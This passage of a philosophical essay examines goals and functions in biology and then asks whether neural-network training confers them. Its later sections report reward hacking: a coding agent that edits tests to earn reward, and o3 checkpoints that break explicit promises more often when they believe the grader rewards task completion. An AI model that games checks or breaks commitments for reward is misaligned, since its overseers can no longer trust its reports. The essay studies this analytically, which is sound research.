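Mayr looked for most programs in the genes. In an interview with Web of Stories, he said that the genetic program is "always involved in one way or another" in goal-directed activities. Some molecular biologists went further. François Jacob wrote that an egg's chromosomes contain "its entire future", and Max Delbrück compared DNA to Aristotle's unmoved mover, which causes change without itself changing.

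A nerve cell and a liver cell have almost the same DNA, but they differ because different genes are active in them. Vitale describes how chemical signals from elsewhere in the cell, and from other cells in the embryo, switch genes on or off, and how conditions outside the body can affect those signals. Okasha concludes that the genome reacts to its surroundings and is not a fixed store of instructions. He thinks Mayr had no good reason to give genes priority over environmental causes.

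Nahas repeats a related criticism by the historian Evelyn Fox Keller that the genetic program requires genes to be both the switches and the things switched. DNA could be a passive store of information that the cell uses, or it could actively control the cell. In 1961 Jacob and his colleague Jacques Monod used "program" for both roles at once, and later evidence has not supported giving DNA so much control.

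A defender of Mayr could point out that computer programs respond to their surroundings too. The instruction "if the room falls below 18 °C, turn on the heating" never changes, but whether the heating comes on depends on the room's temperature. A genome might be a very long list of such instructions. This explains how a fixed program could produce flexible development, but not why DNA should count as the program when it could equally be data that the rest of the cell reads. If the program includes the machinery that reads the DNA, it is no longer just the genome and starts to look like the whole organism.

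Jacob treated the program as an analogy. He noted that people can rewrite a computer's program at will, whereas an animal's experience does not change its DNA.

The objection counts strongly against the idea that a program in the egg controls development, but much less against the explanation of the salmon's turn at the fork, which depends on a trace in the fish's nervous system.

### Replacing the program with a represented goal

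Okasha suggests dropping the evolved program but keeping the idea behind it. On his proposal, a process is goal-directed if it arises partly from an inner state that represents the goal, and that state is essential to explaining how the process works. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists regularly attribute representations to parts of the brain that work without the animal's awareness.

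A system can do this by comparing its present state with the represented goal and changing that state to fit. The salmon's trace of its home water represents the goal, and the fish keeps swimming until the water around it matches. This is negative feedback again, except that the fish measures the error against something stored inside it, so it can head for a stream that has dried up.

The main gain is that one account now covers both the salmon and a person who sets out to write an article, because a conscious intention is one kind of representation. Mayr called both teleonomic and purposive behaviour goal-directed, but could not easily explain what they had in common. Representation is also arguably a more respectable concept than the genetic program, and some sciences need it anyway. The knee jerk is no longer a problem either, as long as nothing in the reflex represents a raised leg.

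The repair blurs Mayr's boundary between teleonomic and purposive behaviour. If all goal-directed processes involve represented goals, purposive behaviour differs from the rest only in that its representations are mental or conscious.

Okasha acknowledges that the repair may exclude some cases. The growth of a tadpole into a frog would count as goal-directed only if something in the tadpole, presumably its genes, represented the frog. The philosopher Nicholas Shea and the biologist John Maynard Smith have defended versions of that idea, but it is more controversial than the claim that brains represent the world. Physiological processes are doubtful cases too. The body keeps the amount of water in the blood steady, but it isn't obvious that anything in the body represents the right amount. If requiring a represented goal turns out to select the wrong processes, Okasha would conclude that the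 processes biologists call goal-directed have no common nature, and that people group them together because they all look like the pursuit of a goal.

Perdeck's young starlings are another awkward case, which Okasha does not discuss. They seem to have inherited something like "fly south-west for a certain number of weeks". This is prearranged information, and it controls their flight. But birds that flew on past their winter quarters can hardly have been comparing their position with a represented destination. It is doubtful whether they meet even Mayr's own requirement of a blueprint, although bird migration was one of his standard examples.

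Okasha could say that the young starlings represent a heading and that their goal is to keep to it. Reaching the winter quarters would then not be the goal of a starling's first migration, even though it is useful to the bird. By the following spring, the same birds had a destination to aim for, because they had already been to their breeding grounds. *Rethinking classic starling displacement experiments* reports that the displaced young starlings took appropriate directions back to them.

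## Functions fixed by selection (adapted features)

A young starling on its first migration probably has no mental picture of its winter quarters, yet those quarters help explain why it flies south-west. Earlier starlings that flew that way reached places where they could survive the winter, and their young inherited the heading. So the flight has a function that the bird need not aim at. Antlers are a simpler case. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

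Mayr put antlers, hearts and eyes in a separate class, *adapted features*, partly because they are "stationary systems" and he thought the word "teleological" unsuitable for anything that doesn't involve movement. Although a heart moves, Mayr distinguished the organ from its activity. The circulation of the blood is a teleonomic process, and the heart is one of the "executive organs" that carry it out. He also had a historical reason. Older writers called such organs teleological because they believed a purposive force had produced them, but on Darwin's account an organ's usefulness is a result that nothing aimed at beforehand.

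The historical reason is better, because selection shapes behaviour as well as anatomy. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, counts the nesting habits of birds and the web-spinning of spiders among adaptations. A turtle's swim ashore is therefore teleonomic if a program controls it, and also adapted if selection favoured it. Mayr allowed that a program could originate in a lucky mutation. Such a mutation could produce a teleonomic process in a single generation, but not an adapted feature, because selection would not yet have favoured any of its effects.

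Ayala, unlike Mayr, called the human hand teleological, arguing that its usefulness for grasping explains why people have hands. The dispute is largely verbal, because Ayala was talking about a form of explanation and Mayr about a kind of phenomenon. Both believed that natural selection had produced the hand.

Mayr also avoided the word "function" here, because biologists use it in two senses. A rabbit's legs have the function of locomotion, which a physiologist can describe without asking why rabbits have legs. They also have a role in the rabbit's life, such as escaping from a fox, and evolution explains this role. Philosophers mostly kept the word and tried to define the second sense.

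### Wright's two conditions

The philosopher Larry Wright published the most influential definition in 1973. According to Wright, the function of X is Z when

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood is the heart's function because it meets two conditions: hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood gets pumped because hearts are there. Hearts also make a sound, but they aren't there because of it, so making the sound fails the first condition. The second condition excludes cases such as oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it combines with haemoglobin, but this is how it gets into the blood, not a result of its being there. Wright thought it would be silly to call combining with haemoglobin the function of oxygen.

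Wright called this kind of causal history a *consequence etiology*. The thing exists or persists because of effects that it, or earlier things of its type, had. Godfrey-Smith (1993) explains in *Functions* that philosophers had not settled on so short a definition before because many of them believed that to explain a thing is to deduce it from laws and other facts. People need their blood circulated, but it doesn't follow that they have hearts, since something else might have circulated it. Wright required only that the effect be part of why the thing is there.

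His definition also separates functions from lucky benefits. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the biologist Richard Levins. In many invertebrates, warmth speeds up development and produces smaller adults. Fruit flies in dry places do better if they are large, because larger flies lose water less easily. In one Middle Eastern population the dry areas are cool, so the flies there grow large and benefit from it. Around Puerto Rico the dry areas are warm, and the flies there are small despite the dryness. Godfrey-Smith denies that the Middle Eastern flies' metabolism has the function of adjusting their size to the humidity, because the effect of warmth on growth is a by-product of fly chemistry and would exist whether or not it helped.

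### The leaking hose

Wright's two conditions count too many effects as functions. In *Wright on functions* (1976), Boorse imagines a scientist who builds a laser that draws chlorine through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak. The scientist goes to mend it but breathes in the gas and falls unconscious. The hole remains because it lets out chlorine, and the chlorine escapes because the hole is there. Both conditions hold, but nobody would say that the hole's function is to release gas.

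Boorse preferred to define a function as a contribution to the goals of a larger system. This definition excludes the hole, which helps nobody, but it lets lucky benefits count as functions again. The philosopher Philip Kitcher described a screw that falls into a machine and happens to make a connection that the machine needs to run but the designer had overlooked. Kitcher was willing to say that the screw's function is to make the connection. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, because the connection doesn't explain why the screw is there.

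Most of Wright's successors kept his idea but narrowed the kind of history that counts. On the *selected-effects theory*, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Ruth Millikan's version applies only to members of a line of copies or descendants, and something earlier members did must help explain why later ones exist. This excludes the hole in the hose, which has no ancestors, and for the same reason it excludes a small rock that stays put in a stream only because it is propping up a larger one.

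Zebra stripes show how the history works. As Garson reports, the leading theory is that stripes deter biting flies. Suppose that one zebra in a hundred had stripes, that young zebras simply inherited stripes or plainness from their parents, and that striped zebras left 5 per cent more offspring because flies bit them less. The ratio of striped to plain zebras would then grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation:

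striped : plain after n generations = (1 : 99) × 1.05ⁿ

Half the zebras would have stripes after about 94 generations, and 99 per cent after about 188. An effect of earlier stripes helps to explain why zebras have stripes today, just as filtering by earlier kidneys helps to explain why animals have kidneys today.

A function need not explain why every member of a species has a trait. In the ruff, a wading bird, about one male in a hundred looks like a female. Selection may keep this form rare because it is advantageous only while it is rare, but its unusual features still have functions.

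The selection that fixes a trait's function is also fairly recent. Penguins' ancestors had wings because wings helped them fly, but penguins have since kept them because they help with swimming. Godfrey-Smith therefore defines a trait's function by the effects that have maintained it under recent selection, and treats the trait's origin as a separate question.

Garson thinks the copying requirement is too strict. Neurons don't have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. He would assign functions to those activities, and to habits that an animal learns by trial and error. This raises the question of whether gradient descent also confers functions. Without the copying requirement, Garson's theory needs another way to exclude pebbles on a beach, since hard ones also outlast soft ones. He tries to exclude them by requiring that the things compete within a population.

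### "Supposed to" and malfunction

A heart in cardiac arrest isn't pumping, but it is still supposed to pump. On the selected-effects theory, this means that hearts exist now because earlier hearts pumped. That history is independent of whether this heart can pump in its present condition, so a heart can have a function it is unable to perform, which is what a malfunction is. Garson compares having a function to being an igneous rock, since both depend on how the thing came about.

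A stopped heart must still count as a heart for us to say that it malfunctions. Defining hearts as organs that can pump would exclude it. A defender of the theory can instead define hearts by descent, as organs that develop in the same way as the ancestral hearts that pumped.

A history of selection may not be the only basis for malfunction. Robert Cummins defined a function as a part's contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, without mentioning the past. Garson doubts that ahistorical definitions of this kind can support a real notion of malfunction. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Cummins's can, because a part malfunctions when it cannot do what other parts of its type do. But if a disease blinded every member of a species, comparing their eyes would reveal nothing unusual. The historical account would still count every eye as malfunctioning, as a vet would.

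Here, saying that a feature is "supposed to" do something doesn't imply approval. The outer coat of a flu virus is supposed to get the virus into a person's cells, even though infection harms the person. A function also doesn't have to be anyone's aim. Garson holds that functions are as independent of human interests as mass or gravity.

### When function and goal differ

The goal and the function of a behaviour often coincide. A male bird's courtship dance has the goal of attracting a mate, and attracting mates is also why selection favoured it. Wright argued that they can differ, and gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. He said that experiments with artificial lights show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. He took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight.

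Okasha corrects the biology by noting that light is the main cue to which the plankton respond, but that selection more likely favoured the response for another advantage that varies with light, such as safety from predators. He agrees with Wright that a behaviour's goal can be one thing and its function a correlate of that thing.

Wright also said that the function might be a further consequence of the goal, and here Okasha disagrees. Suppose that a behaviour b achieves a goal g, which in turn produces a benefit c:

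b → g → c

If selection favoured b because it led to c by way of the goal g, it also favoured b because it led to g. Biologists decide partly by convention which link in such a chain to call the function. They can always choose g, which makes the function the same as the goal.

This limit may well apply to the corrected plankton example. Many fish hunt by sight, so dim water is safer because it is dim. Safety would then result from reaching the goal, and keeping to dim water would count as a function of the behaviour. Separating goal from function cleanly requires a case in which the behaviour produces both the goal and the benefit, but neither causes the other. Newly hatched sea turtles come close to this. At night they crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a natural beach is usually over the sea. Selection favoured the crawl because it took hatchlings to the water,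 but the brightness doesn't cause the water to be there. When a street lamp behind the beach is the brightest light, hatchlings crawl inland towards it.

Even so, a response to a cue does not prove that the cue is the goal. A driver following the signs to Leeds would go the wrong way if somebody turned them round, but her goal is to reach Leeds. Wright's lamp experiments show what the plankton respond to. We would need evidence about their inner workings to tell what, if anything, they are trying to bring about. We need the same kind of evidence for the hatchlings, and for a coding agent that makes tests pass after its developers rewarded passing tests as a sign of working code.

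Okasha's account of the *Portia* spider shows how misleading outward behaviour can be. The spider makes long detours to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appears to scan the ground before setting off. Experiments found that it uses a simple rule, turning one way or another according to whether it sees horizontal lines, although its behaviour looks like planning. The function of the detour is presumably to catch prey, but the rule can work without an inner map of the route.

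### Organisms as executors of adaptations

Biologists often talk as if every organism's overall goal were to maximise its *fitness*, roughly its success in leaving descendants. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha treats this as a metaphor for the behaviour's evolutionary function. The bee has no such desire, and hormones drive its behaviour.

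John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as "fitness-maximizers". Selection favoured certain traits because they helped organisms reproduce, and organisms use them whether or not the traits still help them reproduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, took up the phrase in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. He observed that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. People eat cookies because they like sugar and fat, a taste that evolved because such foods were scarce and valuable to their ancestors.

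An animal pursuing fitness and an animal executing adaptations would behave in much the same way in the conditions under which their traits evolved, but differently elsewhere. Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is therefore the best evidence for choosing between the two descriptions, and it favours Tooby and Cosmides. For example, a reed warbler keeps feeding a cuckoo chick several times her own size. She would stop if she were pursuing fitness, but not if she were executing an adaptation, something like "feed whatever gapes in your nest".

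Organisms can still have goals. A hungry animal may represent food and work out how to reach it, and this ability is one of the adaptations it executes. A person can even set out to have as many grandchildren as possible. The claim is only that fitness explains why organisms have their drives, and that they don't usually pursue fitness itself.

Okasha nevertheless defends talk of organisms pursuing fitness as a useful shorthand, so long as an organism's traits all evolved because they served its reproduction. He calls this condition *unity of purpose*, and it sometimes fails. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant X chromosome with genes that disrupt sperm production. These males produce no sperm carrying a Y, and far fewer viable sperm than other males. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, although it harms the fly.

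Some of an organism's behavior can also serve a parasite rather than the organism itself. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The explanation for the climb is therefore its benefit to the fluke, not to the ant.

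### Why natural selection has no goal

In 1957 the psychologist Robert MacLeod wrote that Darwin had brought purpose back into the natural world. Mayr objected, in a passage reproduced in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), that "purpose" was the wrong word. He wrote that an individual's development and behaviour are purposive but natural selection is "definitely not".

Selection is not a teleonomic process, because such a process needs a program and no program encodes what a species will become. Selection acts on the individuals of one generation and, as Mayr put it, starts afresh in the next. He was willing to call it an optimisation process, but one can tell whether a given change improved adaptation only after it has happened. When a biologist says that species evolved barriers to interbreeding in order to protect their genetic integrity, Mayr translates this as the claim that individuals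 left more offspring if they avoided mating with other species.

Ayala describes a laboratory case in which selection produces a seemingly targeted result. A culture of two or three billion bacteria that need the nutrient histidine contains some twenty to thirty that happen to resist the antibiotic streptomycin. Adding streptomycin kills the rest, and within hours the survivors multiply into billions. The experimenter then moves them to a plate without histidine, where about a hundred that happen to have a mutation letting them grow without it form colonies. The chance of both mutations arising together in one cell is about four in ten million billion, yet the procedure routinely produces such cells. Although the experimenter has the final result in mind, the mutations occur whether or not the bacteria need them, and nothing in the first round of selection prepares for the second.

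Ayala still thought that natural selection is teleological in two ways. It results in greater reproductive efficiency, which he was willing to call its goal, and it produces organs and behaviours directed at ends. He denied that selection tends towards any particular kind of organism. Mayr can accept that selection produces goal-directed organs and behaviours without calling selection itself goal-directed, since a process need not share the properties of its products. Ayala's first claim is harder to defend, because selection does not always make organisms reproduce better. The X chromosome that kills Y-bearing sperm spreads by selection while making the flies that carry it less fertile.

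Mayr conceded that selection might at best fit Peirce's word "finious", which describes processes that merely tend towards a final state. Ayala imagines that if life had existed only in a single, unchanging environment, evolution might have produced the genetic make-up best suited to that environment and then stopped. In Mayr's terms, that make-up would be an end point, like the room temperature at which the iron stops cooling.

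## Which category fits the training process

Training moves a neural network's weights toward a final state where small changes would no longer lower the loss. This movement might be teleomatic, like the cooling of iron; teleonomic, meaning that a program directs it; or adaptive, meaning that it results from something like the selection that gave zebras their stripes.

### Descent as a physical process

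The smallest possible network has a single weight, θ. Suppose that its loss is L = (θ − 3)², which is zero when θ is 3 and rises on either side. The slope of this curve is 2(θ − 3), so with a step size of 0.1 each step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ − 0.2(θ − 3)

At θ = 0 the slope is −6, so the first step adds 0.6. The slope is then −4.8, so the second step adds 0.48. The last column of the table shows what happens if somebody changes θ to 5 just after the third step.

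| Step | θ left alone | Distance from 3 | θ pushed to 5 after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.464 | 1.536 | 1.464, then 5 |
| 4 | 1.771 | 1.229 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.017 | 0.983 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 2.678 | 0.322 | 3.419 |
| 20 | 2.965 | 0.035 | 3.045 |

Each step removes a fifth of the weight's remaining distance from 3, leaving a distance of 3 × 0.8ⁿ after n steps. The excess temperature of cooling iron follows a formula of the same form, and it falls by a fifth in about 3.2 minutes. The weight moves back toward 3 after the push, as the iron cooled again after the blowtorch, and it would approach 3 from any starting value.

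Gradient descent is as teleomatic as cooling if we consider only its path, but no physical force draws θ towards 3. The weight is a number that a chip stores as electric charge, and the chip could store a 7 just as easily. If a programmer changes the minus sign in the update rule to a plus, the weight goes from 0 to −0.6, then to −1.32, and keeps moving away from 3, although the chip and the laws of physics are the same. With the original minus sign, a step size of 1 makes the weight jump between 0 and 6 for ever. The temperature of a piece of iron left in a room can't move steadily away from room temperature or jump back and forth across it.

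By Mayr's standard, the code of a training run belongs in the teleonomic class, though someone might argue that it is merely an outside condition, like the shape of the bowl that brings a marble to rest. Mayr needed the claim that a program is coded information to exclude the bowl from that class, and the code of a training run is coded information.

A large network is also less like the iron than the single weight is. Iron ends at room temperature whatever its history, but a network with billions of weights can settle on many different sets of values. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the result of reinforcement learning can depend on which strategies a system happens to try first. Engineers also commonly stop a run when it has used its allotted computing time, while the loss is still slowly falling, and keep the weights it has reached by then.

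### The run as an executed program

A training script meets Mayr's definition of a program more clearly than DNA does. Engineers write the script before the run starts, and it contains a standard to reach (the loss function) and instructions for getting closer to that standard (the update rule). Nagel complained that nobody observes the programs Mayr attributed to animals, but anyone with access to a training script can read it.

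The standard need not describe the finished product. In the small example, the number 3 appears in the loss, but nobody who trains a language model knows in advance what its weights should be. The loss only scores the weights reached so far. The salmon's memory of its home water likewise encodes only a kind of outcome.

Okasha reads Mayr as also saying that a teleonomic process stops when it reaches its goal. Training fits this loosely, because the weight in the example never quite reaches 3 and another line of the script usually stops the run, such as one that ends it after 20 steps. A programmer could instead write a line that ends the run once the loss falls below a chosen value, and that run would fit the definition well.

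It is harder to say whether the goal of training belongs only to the engineers. In Ramana, Steve and John's *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Steve says that a hammer's function depends on people's intentions. If its owner starts using it only as a doorstop, he thinks there is no deep fact about whether it is still for pounding nails. He contrasts this with a function that a thing has "for itself", which benefits the thing when performed. A training run does not benefit from a low loss, so its purpose is extrinsic, and the later Mayr would presumably have excluded it from the category, as he did other artefacts.

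Yet the script determines where the run is heading, even when the engineers wanted something else. If an engineer mistypes the loss as (θ + 3)², the weight goes to −3, and returns there after a push, although everyone wanted 3. Similarly, if a developer wants working code but writes a reward for passing tests, the run is directed at passing tests. The engineers' purposes explain why there is a run at all. Butlin points out that every real learning procedure comes from natural selection or from design, and so has a function. By that standard, the run with the typing error follows its program perfectly but doesn't perform its function.

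Training is teleonomic if Mayr's definition applies to artefacts, as it does when read consistently. But we learn little about the finished network from this, because two runs of the same script can produce networks with different parts, and the script alone doesn't explain why a particular part is there.

### How far training resembles natural selection

Butlin's comparison of selection and learning is more useful for explaining the parts. He identifies five elements that the two processes share, which the table illustrates with the zebras and the coding agent.

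| Element | Zebras under natural selection | Coding agent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Something with features that can persist or change | A population, in which stripes become more or less common | A network, with its weights and habits |
| An environment | Grassland with biting flies | Files, tests and a scoring rule |
| Inputs | The conditions that each generation faces | The task and the files it opens |
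| Outputs | The effect of stripes on the flies | Edits to the files |
| Feedback that decides which features persist | The number of surviving young | The reward |

Butlin grants that the analogy between training and natural selection is imperfect. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein call it a crucial difference that mutations are random, while training moves the weights toward lower loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats gradient descent as cumulative selection acting on a network's parameters, but has to answer the same objection.

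Random changes can have much the same effect as directed ones if we discard the changes that don't help. Suppose we nudge the single weight up or down by 0.1 at random and keep the new value only if the loss falls. Starting from 0, the weight needs 30 upward nudges to reach 3. Since about half the nudges go the wrong way, this takes about 60 tries, unlike the smooth descent in the table. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a more general result from 2021, that random mutation of a network's weights approximates gradient descent with some added noise.

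The mathematics of the two processes is also close. In Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), a single equation covers both:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the force, which usually points in the direction that improves performance. M rescales f, b covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In the first step of the small example, M is 0.1, f is 6, and b and ξ are zero, so θ increases by 0.6. In an evolving population, M describes how much the organisms' traits vary and how they vary together. A population without variation can't respond to selection, just as the weight wouldn't change if the step size were zero.

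A shared equation doesn't make training a kind of natural selection, though. Frank's law also covers Bayesian inference, which uses probability to update beliefs. Even the cooling of iron fits the law's form, if the force is the difference between the iron's temperature and the room's.

Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in that it doesn't rely on effects a new value has already had, and this matters for functions. Stripes spread because some zebras already had them and flies bit those zebras less. Gradient descent calculated what a small change would do, and moved θ from 0 to 0.6 before the network had ever run with a weight of 0.6. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection here, since the coding agent must edit a test and receive the reward before edits become more probable.

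But even in supervised learning, what a part does affects whether it stays. Once θ is close to 3, gradient descent corrects any move away from that value, because the move would make the network's output worse. If we follow Godfrey-Smith and judge a weight's function by what has recently maintained it, it matters much less that the changes to it were directed.

Natural selection also needs a population, whereas a training run usually adjusts one network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) places the population inside the network, where gradient descent strengthens some patterns of weights and weakens others. Competition is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, because the probabilities of an agent's possible actions must add up to 1. The coding agent began with one edit for every nine repairs, and edits earned ten times as much reward on average. If training simply multiplied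 each behaviour's share by its average reward, the ratio of edits to repairs would go from 1:9 to 10:9 in one round and to 100:9 in the next. The same arithmetic describes how striped zebras became common, although real training takes smaller steps.

Finally, people specify the loss function used in training, whereas nobody specified a fitness function for zebras. In this respect the closest biological parallel is a breeder, or Ayala's experimenter using streptomycin. Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly describe training as "a form of artificial selection". That seems right, except that a breeder has to wait for useful variants to appear and gradient descent does not.

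### Whether trained parts have functions

Zebras have stripes because of what stripes did for earlier zebras, which gives stripes a function. If a network has a certain part because of what that part did in training, perhaps the part has a function too. This is doubtful on Millikan's theory, which assigns functions only to members of a line of copies. Nicholas Shea, whose view Butlin adopts, holds that both natural selection and learning from feedback can confer functions, because each can stabilise a feature through that feature's effects. He includes learning because in nature it too produces complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. The hole in Boorse's hose still has no function on this view, since neither natural selection nor learning preserved it.

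Goldstein and Levinstein apply this idea to language models, arguing that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss during training. They don't think it matters that training changes weights in a chosen direction, because training, like natural selection, sets a standard by which a part can work normally or fail. This is plausible, but "reducing the loss" is too coarse to serve as a function by itself. Every part that training shaped would have the same function, just as every organ would have the function of raising fitness. Biologists say the heart's function is to pump blood because they want to know how the heart in particular raised fitness.

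Interpretability research, which examines the insides of trained networks, can sometimes supply that detail. It usually studies *circuits*, groups of connected units that each carry out an identifiable part of the calculation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss one that Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023, in a network they had trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network placed the numbers on a circle and added them by turning. On a clock, nine is 270 degrees and five is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or two o'clock.

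The network first memorised the sums in its training data, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. By about 10,000 passes through the data, it had developed the circle method and could do new sums too. It then lost the parts that had stored the memorised answers.

The selected-effects theory explains this history well. The circle circuit's function is to add, because adding is how it produced right answers and kept the loss low. The memorising parts once had a function too, but they lost it, much as a penguin's wings lost the function of flight. Engineers often add a small penalty for large weights to the loss, which can lead training to remove parts that still give right answers. Keeping both methods then incurs a larger penalty than keeping one, so the memorising parts had come to raise the loss on balance.

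One could object that the circuit's function may be just to answer the training sums, since only those affected the weights. A similar dispute arises about frogs, which snap at flies and at other small dark things. As Cappelen and Dever report in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that evolutionary history could settle whether a frog's brain represents flies or small, dark, flying things. The circuit's function is easier to determine because the circuit got the training sums right by a method that works for any sum, and the memorising parts show what a mechanism limited to the training sums looks like.

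Functions might also belong to a network's *activations*, the temporary numbers that its units produce while handling one input. Training preserves weights, not activations, so an activation would get its function from the weights that regularly produce it. Goldstein and Levinstein's example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. A separate program could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered those activations, the network's predicted moves changed as if the board had changed. The loss did not refer to a board, but tracking one helps to predict legal moves, so the activations probably have the function of tracking the board.

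"Probably" is needed because the researchers altered the network only after it had been trained. Their experiment shows what the activations do now, but a selected-effect function depends on why training preserved the weights that produce them. To find out, researchers could compare copies of the weights saved during training and check whether predictions improved as the board-tracking activations developed. They could also repeat the training while preventing the activations from affecting the output. If the same activations still appeared, improved prediction would not explain them.

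Some parts of a network survive training even though they do nothing to reduce the loss. If the small example had a second weight, φ, that started at 0.7 and didn't affect the loss, the slope in that direction would be zero and φ would still be 0.7 at the end. In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, John makes the same point about junk DNA, which evolution produced but which has no function. He also describes how one might compress the weights of a network that plays Go by specifying its design and training objective. This would convey much of the structure but leave a random remainder, which he expects to be large.

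Useful parts also have by-products, such as the sound of a beating heart. Suppose a circuit helps the coding agent notice failing tests, and also responds when a user writes that she has failed an exam. If nothing like her message occurred in training, the second response has no function, however consistent it is, but it might still matter a great deal to her. Safety researchers therefore can't study only the functions of a network's parts, because training neither favoured nor opposed many of the effects that concern them.

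Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's functions besides its training history: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's own survival, and the goals of the people and the AI taken together. They don't choose one, but suggest preferring whichever would give the most knowledge to people interpreting the system.

Their imaginary system SmartCredit shows why the choice matters. Its programmers train it to reproduce the credit scores that human assessors once gave. Suppose those assessors marked people down for living in certain streets, and SmartCredit develops a circuit that does the same. If the training history determines the circuit's function, that function is to match the assessors, and the circuit works perfectly. If the designers' intentions determine it, the function is to help estimate who will repay a loan, and the circuit is malfunctioning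 if the streets are irrelevant to that. An auditor should probably consider both the training history, to explain why the circuit exists, and the designers' intentions, to explain what is wrong with it.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In reinforcement learning, reward is the feedback that preserves or changes a network's parts. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this does not mean the finished system must want reward. Reward, he writes, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In his example, a person trains an AI to put trash in a can by pressing a button whenever it does so. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, which at that stage are probably simple ones such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it".

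Suppose the AI later discovers what the button does. It could now press the button itself, but Turner doubts it would, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash and has never strengthened any thought about the button. This AI isn't a "reward optimizer", a term Turner reserves for a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

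Turner disputes the inference that training should select systems that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness, which is Tooby and Cosmides's point about adaptations. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

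Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in practice, since a real machine that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. He later limited his essay to methods such as policy gradients, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer Gwern disagreed with him, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

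Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment that a policy of doing whatever will be rewarded tends to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Turner's example requires the red object to coincide perfectly with the reward, and Christiano called the equivalent assumption about real tasks "an extremely strong condition". If some of the coding agent's tests are faulty, for example, an agent that aims only to write working code will sometimes lose reward that a reward-seeking agent would collect, and training will slightly favour the reward-seeking agent each time.

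Steve Byrnes suggested softening Turner's claim so that it denies only that a trained agent must end up pursuing reward. The comparison with evolution supports the weaker claim. Chris van Merwijk thought part of the dispute was verbal. He argued that once people agree that reward acts only by strengthening existing computations, calling it an objective, or refusing to, adds nothing to their account of how training works.

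*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that several quite different motives can earn equally high reward in training. A system might seek reward itself, seek something else that it can get only by doing well in training, or have a mix of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Which of these emerges depends on other influences, including what the network learned before reinforcement learning.

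*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If an agent trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that helps with one of them is strengthened only there, but the habit of working out what will earn reward can be strengthened in all hundred. Turner had mentioned this possibility, and had said that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This gap is significant because a language model has usually read about rewards and graders before it receives any reward, whereas no animal had a concept of fitness for evolution to work on.

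The most direct evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied saved copies of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They further trained one version of each copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and a second version on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave the models a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

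| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A simple drive to finish tasks, like the trash-collecting habit in Turner's example, doesn't explain the late model's results. The model usually left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader preferred honesty, so its behavior depended on what it had learned about the grader.

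These results count against a confident prediction that reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking, but not against Turner's logical point that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. Højmark and colleagues cite that point, and they had to measure reward-seeking because the training method didn't imply it. Their measure doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

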